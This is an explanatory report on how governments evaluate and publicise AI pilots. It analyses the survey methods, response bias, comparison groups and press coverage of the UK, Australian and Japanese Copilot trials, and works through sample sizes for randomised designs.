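# How governments evaluate and disclose the results of AI pilots, and what oversight bodies can learn from them

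## What a government AI pilot is, and who depends on its results

A government AI pilot is a trial of an artificial intelligence system in real public work, on a limited scale and for a limited time, before anyone decides whether to use it more widely. The system might draft letters for a few dozen caseworkers, or answer questions from some visitors to a government website. When the pilot ends, officials and ministers rely on its results to decide whether to extend, change or drop the system. The oversight bodies that later check their work, such as audit offices and legislative committees, also depend on the results, as does the public.

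Much of what researchers know about how pilots go wrong comes from policy pilots in welfare benefits, health services and schools, which governments ran long before they piloted software.

### Pilots, proofs of concept, rollouts and deployments

*AI transition stages and dimensions* places a pilot between a proof of concept and deployment, and illustrates the three stages with an imaginary tool. It is part of the guidance that the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), Australia's federal adviser on technology, announced in March. In the proof of concept, an agency uses old case files to build a tool and find out whether generative AI can summarise long policy documents at all. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division uses the tool on real documents, with sensitive passages blacked out, and reports on its accuracy and usability. In deployment, which the Digital Transformation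 Agency calls production, everyone has the tool and the IT department supports it.

A proof of concept usually runs on synthetic data and tests only whether an idea has merit, and its developers expect that it may fail. A pilot uses live or nearly live data, so the agency has to contain any failure. At the end of the pilot, the agency decides whether to scale up.

A phased rollout, which is not in the Australian scheme, is easy to mistake for a pilot because in both cases some offices have the tool while others wait. The agency would be running a phased rollout if it had already signed a three-year contract for the summariser and switched it on in one division each month. Trouble in the first division might change the training, but would be unlikely to stop the second from getting the tool.

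In *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that officials could still adjust in light of the evidence. His panel counted well over 100 pilots in five years, including programmes whose content ministers had already fixed. Genuine trials, meanwhile, had names like "pathfinder" and "trailblazer", and one minister described choosing a label from a list of options. A programme's name is therefore poor evidence of whether it is a pilot, and it is more useful to ask whether a bad result could still change the decision.

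Official counts can also combine different stages. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37% had deployed AI and 70% were "piloting or planning" it, though these figures are now old. The 70% includes both bodies running pilots and bodies only planning to use AI, so it doesn't show how many pilots were under way.

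### Why governments run pilots

It would be natural to assume that governments run pilots to find out whether something works. Sometimes they do. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, examined three large English health and social care pilots of the mid-2000s, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. They distinguished four purposes, and found more than one at work in every programme:

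- to experiment, that is, to test whether a policy achieves its aims
- to learn how to run it
- to demonstrate it, by having capable sites show others how it is done
- to begin implementing it, as the opening step of a national rollout

Only an experiment depends on what medical researchers call equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about whether the new treatment beats the old one.

A pilot's purpose shapes what the team measures. To find out whether the document summariser works, a team would compare officers who have it with officers who do not, and count errors and hours. To learn how to run it, the team would watch where officers get stuck and what training they lack. For a demonstration, managers would probably pick the keenest division and collect its successes. Once ministers have settled on a rollout, the useful numbers measure progress, such as licences issued, staff trained and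 people logging in each week. Any of these can yield an honest report, but a reader may mistake one kind for another and treat heavy use among enthusiasts as proof that the tool improves the work.

A pilot's purpose can also change while it is running, and Ettelt and colleagues found that this could undermine the evaluation. One of their cases, the Partnerships for Older People Projects, began as a way to gather ideas from 29 local partnerships. The Department of Health later asked for a measurement of overall impact. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to build a comparison from a national household survey. In another case, 13 councils tested personal budgets for social care by allocating them at random. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that the budgets would become national policy. Council staff then had to prepare for the rollout while explaining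 to people in the control group why they could not have a budget yet.

A government may pay for a rigorous trial of a policy and then pre-empt the result. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) draws on Donald Campbell, an early advocate of such experiments, who argued in 1969 that politicians commit themselves to a policy before they test it and then cannot risk seeing it fail. On this account, the trial serves to persuade. Officials hoped that a randomised trial of telehealth, the remote monitoring of patients at home, would win over sceptical clinicians and help make the case to the Treasury. A more charitable reading is that ambiguity about a pilot's purpose can be useful, because it lets ministers, local managers and researchers work together without first agreeing on what the pilot is for.

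The evidence covers only three programmes from one department. The researchers chose them in negotiation with its officials, who probably steered them towards the better evaluated ones. If anything, this makes the findings more worrying, since these pilots had unusually strong evaluations. However, none of them involved AI, and a minister has less at stake in an email-drafting tool than in a reform of social care, though a flagship AI programme with a savings target looks more like the English cases.

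### What an evaluation measures

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which officials in British central government use to plan evaluations, describes three kinds of evaluation. A process evaluation examines how people carried out the pilot and used the system, including which tasks they gave it, what got in the way and what they would change. An impact evaluation tries to establish what changed because of the system. A value-for-money evaluation weighs the benefits against the costs, which for an AI tool would include the time staff spend checking its output. It generally relies on the impact findings, because only benefits that the tool caused can count in its favour.

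Showing that a tool caused an improvement is hard because evaluators need to know what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it, usually from a comparison group of people or cases without the tool.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Fifty volunteers in a benefits office get an AI assistant. Before the pilot each of them closed 11 cases a day, and during it they close 12. Over the same weeks, their colleagues without the assistant go from 9 cases to 10. The same data then support three different estimates of what the assistant did:

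- volunteers against colleagues at the end: 12 − 10 = 2 extra cases a day
- volunteers against their own past: 12 − 11 = 1 extra case
- the volunteers' gain minus the colleagues' gain: (12 − 11) − (10 − 9) = 0

The estimate of two cases suffers from selection bias because the people who volunteered were already faster. The estimate of one case includes the effect of anything else that sped up the whole office, such as a simpler form. The calculation that gives zero, which evaluators call difference-in-differences, deals with both problems. But it is right only if the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the assistant, which nobody can check directly. Assigning access by lottery is a stronger remedy because, with enough people, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record.

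AI tools are well suited to randomised trials. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, points out that an agency can control exactly who uses a digital system and when. It can randomly choose who gets access, or who gets it early, or it can open the tool to everyone and randomly choose who receives training or encouragement to use it. Evaluation is still difficult because developers keep changing the system during the trial, and because it is hard to establish a baseline (a measurement of how things stood before) for work that involves a lot of judgement. The UK government also acknowledged that few impact evaluations of AI existed at that point.

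Two common kinds of evidence can be mistaken for an impact evaluation. One comes from benefits management, the routine by which project managers track whether promised gains appear. It records that processing times fell, for example, but not why. The other comes from "test and learn", in which a team tries something small, adjusts it and tries again. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) presents the new guidance as a move towards "learning how to improve in real-time". This approach suits software, but the UK government warns in the guidance that such testing does not replace a robust evaluation of the whole. An auditor who receives only test-and-learn findings may see how the tool improved over six months but not whether it is better than the old way of working.

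### Who needs the results, and for what

Most of the information starts with the project team and travels upwards and outwards. The people along the way have different decisions to make.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they need from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | What to fix, and whether the tool is ready for more users | Errors, complaints, process findings |
| Department | Whether to pay for wider use | Impact and full cost, against the old way of working |
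| Minister | Whether to back the tool and answer for it in public | The main result, how uncertain it is, and who might lose out |
| Auditor | Whether the department spent well and had grounds for its decision | Methods, baseline data, and success criteria with a date on them |
| Legislative committee | Whether to press the government, change the law or question the budget | An account to set beside the minister's |
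| Public | Whether to trust the system or contest its use | What the agency tried, on whom, and with what result |

People shorten pilot findings at nearly every step, and there is a reasonable case for it. Some of the policy officials Jowell consulted thought the findings were complex enough to need "translation" before release, even within their own departments, because readers would otherwise infer too much. Nearly everyone he consulted also agreed that eventual publication was an important check on government because it stops officials from burying inconvenient results.

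In 2011, before the scientific papers on the telehealth trial appeared, the Department of Health published "headline findings" that gave percentage reductions in deaths and emergency admissions. According to Ettelt and colleagues, the department left out the researchers' caveats and added savings estimates that were not part of the research. The prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success". The later papers did confirm fewer deaths and hospital admissions among telehealth users. But the cost analysis did not appear until 2013, so for well over a year people outside the project had only the favourable results. It found that adding telehealth to patients' usual care was poor value for money.

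Auditors and committees get involved late and depend on what the department chose to record. If nobody wrote down at the start what would count as success, an auditor has little to judge the result against. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context and principles* lists unclear success criteria among the common reasons AI proofs of concept go no further. Jowell liked the idea of publishing such criteria before a trial but doubted it would work, because he thought officials would hedge them until they meant nothing. He settled for a publication timetable announced in advance. The UK government's stated policy has since gone further. Its *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) describes an expectation of transparency by default, including registering evaluation plans in advance where proportionate.

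Someone also has to be responsible for collecting the results. In 2024 it was not yet clear who would evaluate the AI pilots in central government or decide which ones to extend, according to *Whitehall and AI*, a commentary by Aiyar-Majeed and Gill for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about public spending, found in 2025 that the government still had no systematic way of gathering lessons from the pilots.

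### Why the pilot stage matters for oversight

A pilot is often the last stage at which a government can easily stop a project. The Digital Transformation Agency associates full production with long-term contracts, integration into other government systems and a low tolerance for failure, all of which make withdrawal expensive. Political pressure to continue also grows. Officials told Jowell that once ministers had announced a major policy, the momentum behind a national rollout was sometimes impossible to resist, and departments ended up correcting avoidable flaws later at greater expense. He compared a pilot to an insurance policy and argued that a pilot that exposes a bad idea should count as a success. In one department, pilots had taken only 0.5% to 2% of programme budgets.

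The comparison with the old way of working is also easiest to make during the pilot. In the benefits office, the estimate of zero relied on figures from before the pilot and on colleagues who did not have the assistant. Once the whole office has it, no comparison group is left, and if nobody collected the earlier figures, it is usually too late to start. Evaluators can sometimes still make a comparison by using statistical methods or, in a staggered rollout, by comparing offices that get the assistant early with those that get it later.

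A pilot can also make a useful tool look like a failure. Staff need time to get used to a new system, and Jowell heard of trials so short that they suggested a failure which later evidence contradicted. With AI, the supplier may also have replaced the model by the time the evaluators report. An overseer who treats every pilot result as final will sometimes reject a useful tool. Still, overseers can change the most by asking sceptical questions at the pilot stage, and the rules do not always reflect that. In the United States, for instance, federal agencies may exempt some pilots from the safeguards that otherwise apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

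Anyone overseeing a pilot therefore needs to establish whether the result was sound and whether it reached the people who needed it. A pilot can do one without the other. The telehealth trial was randomised and had more than 6,000 participants, which is about as sound as policy evidence gets, but the prime minister declared it a success before the cost figures were published. A staff survey with no comparison group can reach Parliament and the newspapers within weeks, before anyone knows whether the tool made any difference.

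## Staff surveys and diaries: the trials of office assistants

In June 2025 the UK government announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, had saved civil servants an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure came from a survey in which staff estimated their own savings, and the trial had no comparison group. Copilot puts a large language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It can draft documents, summarise meetings and search the files that a user has permission to open.

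A self-report is a result based on what users say. Self-reports are quick and cheap to collect, and for much office work they have no obvious alternative, because nobody knows how many briefings a good policy official should produce in a week. Their value depends heavily on who answers and how evaluators ask the question.

### How 7,115 answers became 26 minutes a day

The Government Digital Service, the UK's central digital team, gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The bodies included the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, and none of the 12 had tried more than 300 licences before. The service's report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), is based on usage logs for 14,500 users, five focus groups and a survey that 7,115 people answered towards the end of the trial.

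The headline figure comes from a single survey question, in four steps:

1. Each respondent picked a band for the average time that Copilot saved them per day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour".
2. The evaluators replaced each band with its midpoint, so that a band of 20 to 30 minutes, say, would count as 25. They counted everyone in the top band as saving exactly 60 minutes.
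3. They averaged these values and got 26 minutes.
4. They scaled this up to a full working year and got 13 days. Over 225 working days, for example, 26 minutes a day adds up to 97.5 hours, which is 13 days of seven and a half hours.

The 60-minute ceiling is cautious, since someone who believed they saved two hours is counted as saving only one. The bottom of the scale errs in the other direction because it had no option for losing time. A person who spent 20 minutes a day correcting Copilot's drafts could only choose "none or less than 5 minutes". Seventeen percent of respondents noticed no clear saving, and it is impossible to tell how many of them lost time.

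A bigger problem is that only 36% of licence holders answered. One way to see how much this matters is to assume that the other 12,885 people saved nothing at all:

(7,115 × 26 + 12,885 × 0) ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes a day

That is less than five days a year. The assumption is surely too harsh, because the logs show that about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in any 30 days, so many people who ignored the survey must have used the tool. If they saved half as much time as the respondents, the average would be about 18 minutes. But the respondents seem to have been keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders went a month without using it. If everyone had answered, the average would probably have been between 9 and 26 minutes, but the survey can't be used to narrow that range. The real saving could even be below 9 minutes,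 because respondents may have overestimated theirs.

The Government Digital Service told readers that the savings were self-reported and should be read alongside other research. It also acknowledged that it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved. Its discussion of the trial's limits is less helpful because it omits the low response rate and the missing comparison group, which could have inflated the result. It lists the short timetable, the Christmas break, busy staff, uneven support and a product that kept changing, most of which would explain why people used Copilot less than they might have.

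### A diary that could record lost time

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences, and its own analysts evaluated the results. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that about 70% of the licences went to volunteers. The other 30% went to staff picked at random within each grade and directorate, to make the users more representative of the department as a whole. This was not a randomised trial. The department did not collect diaries from staff without a licence, so it had nothing to compare the users' diaries with. It openly acknowledged this and labelled part of its design "evidence-without-a-counterfactual".

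The department asked every licence holder to keep a diary of the tasks they used Copilot for during one week, in most cases in mid-November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering about 1,400 tasks.

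Roughly a third of the volunteers returned a diary, compared with fewer than a fifth of the people the department had picked at random, and volunteers supplied 82% of the total. The analysts decided not to reweight the results, having found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups. This is mild evidence that enthusiasm did not drive the findings. However, only about 54 of the people picked at random returned a diary, and because they chose to fill in the spreadsheet, they are no longer much of a random sample.

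The analysts calculated the time saved on a task as the estimated time without Copilot minus the time taken with it. The most useful part of the method is that they counted all the time spent as a loss if the person had not used the output, or had only done the task because Copilot was there.

Suppose an official spends half an hour making an illustration for a slide with Copilot, and estimates that it would have taken two hours by hand. The unadjusted saving is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 hours. If she leaves the picture out, or says she wouldn't have made one without Copilot, the department adjusts the figure to −0.5 hours, because she has half an hour less for other work and no saving to offset it. This adjustment changed the department's average for generating images from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost.

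| Task | Cases | Hours saved, unadjusted | After counting unused outputs as losses | After also counting extra tasks as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
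| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

When people did a task only because Copilot made it easy, the department counted all the time they spent on it as lost, even though the task may have been worth doing. That rule is right for measuring whether the tool freed up time, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the tool was useful. The difference matters a good deal for brainstorming, where most of the lost time came from tasks that people would not otherwise have done.

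Even after stricter accounting, the department's saving is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes a day. Multiplying the department's average for each kind of task by the number of cases gives roughly 1,400 hours saved before the adjustments and 600 after them, a cut of more than half. Across 300 diaries, 600 hours is two hours a week each, or about 24 minutes per working day. However, both exercises relied on people guessing how long a task would have taken, and in both about a third of the users answered. If the department's other licence holders saved nothing, the diaries would imply an average of about 7 minutes a day.

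The department sensibly warned readers not to compare its findings with those of other departments in the trial, because each had chosen its own methods and aims. But twelve organisations tested the same product over the same months. If they had used the same diary and the same rule for counting wasted effort, Parliament would have been able to see where the product worked best.

### Watching people do the work

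Because it was worried about relying on self-reports, the department also observed 11 staff, six with Copilot and five without, as they shared their screens and did short fictional tasks. An analyst who did not know which group had produced each piece of work marked it out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
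| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Short email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users were slower at data analysis and made more errors than non-users, although staff who kept diaries had reported that Copilot saved them time on this kind of work. Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much worse, so a survey that measured only time saved would have counted them as a success.

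These numbers are weak evidence. Three users did each task, compared with three non-users on the first two tasks and two on the others, so one slow reader could account for much of the half-hour gap in summarising. The Department for Business and Trade advised caution about the results, but it also concluded that the sessions showed trends similar to the diaries, "suggesting bias had small impacts on time saving findings". Eleven people are too few to establish that, and the department itself reported that the sessions and the diaries conflicted on two of the four tasks.

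The department's best-known finding is that it found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity. Colleagues of Copilot users had not noticed any improvement either. But the evaluators explained that they had collected little data on productivity because it was not a key aim. They did not measure output, so the finding does not show that output stayed the same. They relied instead on people's accounts of how they used the time saved. Some said they had moved on to more strategic work, while others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk, and a walk would not show up in the department's output even if it did them good.

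### Australia's earlier trial

Australia had run into most of these problems a few months earlier. Its government tried Copilot in 56 agencies from January to June 2024, and the Digital Transformation Agency reported the results in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024). About 5,765 licences went to staff who had volunteered. The agency surveyed participants three times and, unlike the British surveys, recorded what they expected before they used Copilot. But responses fell from 1,556 before use to 831 at the end, or about one for every seven licences.

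Among those who did answer, 69% agreed that Copilot helped them work faster and 61% that it improved the quality of their work. Most (86%) wanted to keep it, but only a third used it daily. Up to 7% said it added time to some of their activities, and the need to check and edit its output reduced the time saved.

In *Methodological limitations*, the Digital Transformation Agency compared the respondents with the workforce, and the differences are large. Information technology staff made up 5% of the public service but 22% of those who completed the final survey, while people who deliver services to the public made up 26% of the service but only 4% of respondents. Senior executives were nearly three times as common among respondents as in the service as a whole, and they were also the group most positive about Copilot. The agency also gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which accounts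 for chance variation in a random sample but not for the fact that these people volunteered, first for the tool and then for the survey.

Individual agencies sometimes learned more by studying their own staff. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* reported that almost two-thirds of users found Copilot beneficial for basic administrative work, but that it was of limited value for complex tasks. The trial lasted 14 weeks and involved 218 people, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*. The Treasury's evaluators thought staff had used Copilot less because it fell short of their expectations. This finding is useful, and self-report is a good way to obtain it.

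### From the evaluators' caveats to the announcements

On 2 June 2025 the UK government published the cross-government findings, issued a press release and informed Parliament in a written statement, *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025). In the statement, ministers described a "robust methodology" and a strong impact on time savings. They listed two limitations: 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and the professions that saved the least time were also the least satisfied. They did not explain that the 26 minutes was an average of users' own estimates, that about a third of the users had answered, or that there was no comparison group. They did call for better tracking of benefits in future.

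The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, described the savings as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. Saving 13 days for each of 20,000 people makes 260,000 days, and dividing by a working year of about 230 days gives 1,130. So the government credited every licence holder with the average saving of the survey respondents. If non-respondents saved no time, the figure would be about 400.

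A note at the end of the press release discloses that the savings were self-reported, but describes them as "averaged across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals". That cannot be literally true, because only 7,115 people answered the survey. A journalist who read the note would have believed that all 20,000 had answered.

Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the result, took part in the announcement. The government's press release quotes the head of Microsoft UK, who called the technology's potential "profound". Microsoft also published *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* on its own site, which has nearly the same text as the release and repeats the note about the full cohort. It also advertised a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, with the Government Digital Service as joint host. The Government Digital Service advises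 departments on whether tools like this are worth having, so it is awkward for it to present the evidence at the seller's marketing event, though there is nothing improper about an evaluator explaining its findings to people who might use them.

In an article for business leaders, Microsoft acknowledged that the results reflected self-reported experiences, then concluded a few paragraphs later that AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast". Calculating a return on investment requires the cost as well as the benefit, and the trial's figure of 26 minutes saved is only an estimate of the benefit. The Department for Business and Trade was still working on its own value-for-money assessment when it published. Microsoft also captioned a chart as though all 20,000 workers had reported their savings. The chart shows average savings of 11 minutes a day for tax staff and more than 35 for project delivery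 staff, which is hard to reconcile with the Government Digital Service's summary that results were "consistent across grades and professions". For a decision about buying licences for tax offices, the 11-minute figure is far more relevant than the 26-minute one.

According to Microsoft, nine of the 12 departments kept their licences, and the government later expanded to 31,000 licences. Paying for licences is stronger evidence than reporting satisfaction in a survey, but it isn't independent confirmation if the departments renewed because of the survey.

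Much the same happened in Australia. The evaluators wrote of "perceived" improvements, but Vivek Puthucode, who runs Microsoft's public sector business there, wrote that the evaluation showed Copilot "delivers significant productivity gains". His article, *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* (2024), first reported savings of "up to an hour a day" and later called them "one-hour daily time savings", presenting the maximum as the typical case. The evaluators were partly to blame, because their summary used both "up to an hour" and "around an hour". Trade journalists did better, with iTnews pointing out in *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* that the findings rested entirely on users' self-assessments and that executives were over-represented.

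Departments can also leave out findings when they summarise their own work. Two officials at the Department for Business and Trade introduced its evaluation in a blog post, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025). They were open about the tasks on which Copilot had saved no time, but left out the finding about productivity. The post went up in late September 2025, nearly four months after the 26-minute figure was in the news.

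Such announcements still express the benefits of AI in staff time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tested coding assistants with more than 1,000 government developers and concluded from their reports that the tools saved 28 working days a year, according to Government Transformation's *Government coders save 28 days a year with AI tools*. In June 2026 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, promised that AI would save the Ministry of Justice "thousands of days" of staff time, as Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reported.

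### What staff can and cannot tell an evaluator

Users can reliably report whether they like a tool, what they tried to do with it and where it failed them. The British and Australian trials had very similar results on these points. Staff found Copilot most helpful for summarising and drafting, but those in policy and legal work found that it handled nuance poorly, and many people were disappointed with it in Excel and PowerPoint. A department could use these findings to decide who should get licences without knowing exactly how many minutes Copilot saves.

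Self-reports can also reveal benefits that nobody was looking for. In all three trials, staff with disabilities or conditions such as dyslexia said Copilot helped them, and one official with ADHD told the Department for Business and Trade that it had "levelled the playing field". The department's statistics on this are weaker evidence than its interviews. It ran 14 tests on groups with different health conditions, using a 10% significance threshold. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two positive results from that many tests, and the department got three. Since the interviews and the other trials also suggest a benefit, it is worth testing properly.

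Logs are a better source for usage than memory, but their results also depend on how active use is defined. The Government Digital Service counted people as active if they had used Copilot once in the previous 30 days, which gave an adoption rate of about 80%. The Department for Business and Trade looked at shorter periods and found that 64% of licence holders used it in a typical week and 30% on a typical working day. Over the whole pilot, its users averaged just over one Copilot action per working day. All of these figures are correct, but an oversight body that received only the first would assume much heavier use.

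Self-reports are least reliable for time saved, because respondents have to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool. An official who drafts a letter with Copilot in 20 minutes never wrote that letter without it, so if she reports that it would have taken 50 minutes, she is guessing. Some staff in the British trial may also have guessed high to argue for keeping Copilot, since they knew their access would end and 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without it. Sceptics may have understated the time saved, so the direction of the bias is uncertain, but they were probably less likely to have a licence or to fill in a form about it.

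People also cannot report mistakes they failed to notice. When the Department for Business and Trade asked whether Copilot had ever presented false information as fact, 22% of respondents said yes and 43% said no. Those who said no may have used Copilot only to tidy up emails, or they may have believed false information it gave them. Asking managers does not solve the problem. In the Australian trial, most managers thought their teams' efficiency and quality had improved, but 61% of managers in one survey could not confidently recognise work that Copilot had helped to produce.

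Even an accurate figure for minutes saved per person would not show whether the organisation got more done. If one official writes longer papers in less time, a colleague may spend longer reading them. To find out, evaluators would need to measure the office's output and use a comparison group.

### Evaluations published in 2026

All of these trials tested products from 2024, and the products changed while the trials were running. Puthucode counted more than 60 updates to Copilot during the six-month Australian trial. Partway through the British trial, Microsoft introduced agents, which are assistants that a department can connect to its own data, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. The minutes saved are therefore poor estimates of what a current assistant would save, though the problems with the surveys remain.

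Evaluations published in 2026 do not necessarily contain newer evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), which did survey a comparison group, covers a trial that ended in March 2025. The Department for Business and Trade also tested its own assistant, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. That was too late to inform any decision about that version. In *From Redbox to Assist building AI tools that balance innovation and trust* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade had already described replacing the general chat window with tools for particular jobs, under a new name.

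Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of an assistant called Gennai in May 2026, covering about 180,000 officials. The news site AiSeek reported in *Government AI 'Gennai' launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026) that the trial will run until March 2027 and that the agency will use the results to plan full use. The first survey results came out in October. According to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), the assistant saved each user an estimated 1.83 hours per week, or about 22 minutes a day, and 31.2% of respondents rarely or never used it.

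This trial tested a newer tool with a familiar method and, as in earlier trials, fewer people answered the survey (6,439) than took part. Some respondents' comments show the limits of measuring time saved. According to AiSeek, one person's work took longer with AI but reached a higher standard, which an average of minutes saved would count as a failure. Others worried that tasks would shift from colleagues who could not use AI to those who could. The agency started offering AI agents on 20 October, days before the results appeared, so the survey can provide little evidence about them.

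The Digital Agency gave out access in stages, and about 100,000 officials had it by the end of May. The roughly 80,000 still waiting would have made a ready comparison group.

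## Comparison groups and randomised trials

The figure of 26 minutes a day came from surveys that covered only people who had Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system and jobcentres, took part in the same cross-government trial but also surveyed staff without a licence. This made its evaluation much stronger than the others, but it still could not establish how much time Copilot saved.

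### Users and non-users at the Department for Work and Pensions

Between October 2024 and March 2025 the department gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. Frontline staff in jobcentres received none. In February 2025 the evaluators surveyed every licence holder, and 1,716 replied (48%). In March they invited a random sample of 9,300 people without a licence, chosen to match the licence holders' mix of grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied (27%).

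Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This is better than asking users how many minutes they have saved, because they don't have to estimate how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

The evaluators then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how large the gap between the two groups would be if their members were alike in directorate, grade, gender, age, type of job, health, interest in AI and experience with AI tools. They fixed the method and their eleven main tests before collecting any data, so they could not pick the most flattering calculation afterwards. They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Users also scored 0.56 points higher than comparable non-users on a 7-point scale of job satisfaction, and 0.49 points higher when rating the quality of their own work.

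The 19 minutes is the average saving per task across the eight tasks, not the total saved per day. The estimates for single tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day. When the survey asked users directly, they reported saving a total of only about 37 minutes a day, counting each answer at the middle of its band and the top band as one hour.

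The two figures are hard to reconcile. Searching, summarising and writing overlap, so some respondents may have counted the same minutes under several tasks, and few people know how long they spend on email. Time spent is also an imperfect guide to time saved, since a person who writes twice as many emails in half the time each would show no saving. The trade press did not report these problems. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, wrote for Civil Service World that staff had saved 19 minutes per day, and most readers of the department's own summary would have understood the result the same way.

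The choice of controls also had a large effect on the estimate. It was 10 minutes without any adjustment and 11 after adjusting for job, grade, age and health, but it rose to 19 when the evaluators added interest in AI. They attribute the rise to people who are keen on AI spending longer on these tasks anyway, which would have hidden part of Copilot's effect. That may be right, but the evaluators asked people to recall their earlier interest after months of using the tool, and using it may have affected what they remembered. The department acknowledged this problem. It also warned that self-selection could exaggerate the benefits, although adjusting for interest in AI had raised its estimate.

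One survey answer therefore shifted the result by 8 minutes, while the published margin of error is 2 or 3 minutes either way. That margin covers chance variation between samples, so thousands of extra responses would have narrowed it without correcting for differences the survey failed to capture.

The department listed three main limits: it had not allocated licences at random, it had no baseline, and every outcome was self-reported. The missing baseline matters most for job satisfaction. Nobody recorded how satisfied these people were before October 2024, so the gap of 0.56 points may predate the trial. Staff whom colleagues put forward for new software could easily have been happier at work to begin with. The department nevertheless concluded that the effects were "consistent across model specifications", which is true of perceived quality but not of time saved.

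### Why random allocation removes selection bias

Regression can adjust only for measured factors. Evaluators can measure keenness only poorly by asking about it, and they will probably not think to ask who has a supportive manager.

A lottery balances the groups on both counts, on average, because a keen applicant is as likely to miss out as a reluctant one. Any difference between the groups at the end then comes from either the tool or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Picking users at random, as the Department for Business and Trade did for some of its licences, does not achieve this unless evaluators also track the people who were not picked.

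Random assignment does not prevent bias from entering later in a trial. If half the people in each group ignore the final survey, those who respond are a self-selected sample. Users also know that they have the tool, so their enthusiasm can inflate the results they report. A good trial therefore needs results from nearly everyone, preferably taken from records or from assessors who do not know who used the tool.

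In its guidance on AI evaluations, the UK government tells evaluators to explore randomised designs first and to rule them out only where they are not feasible or appropriate. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, also describes randomised trials as the most robust way to measure the impact of an AI tool.

### How many people a trial needs

Office-assistant trials with thousands of licences are much larger than a basic randomised trial has to be. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of people needed in each group:

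n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the effect the evaluators want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The value of z₁ limits the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, at which a useless tool would appear to have an effect in one trial out of 20. The value of z₂ limits the risk of missing a real effect. It is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the trial would detect an effect of size δ four times out of five.

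Take an effect of 19 minutes and assume a standard deviation of 60 minutes:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² ÷ 19² ≈ 157 people per group

The 60-minute standard deviation is a cautious guess. The margins of error that the Department for Work and Pensions published imply a figure of roughly 40 minutes, and if that is right, 70 people per group would be enough.

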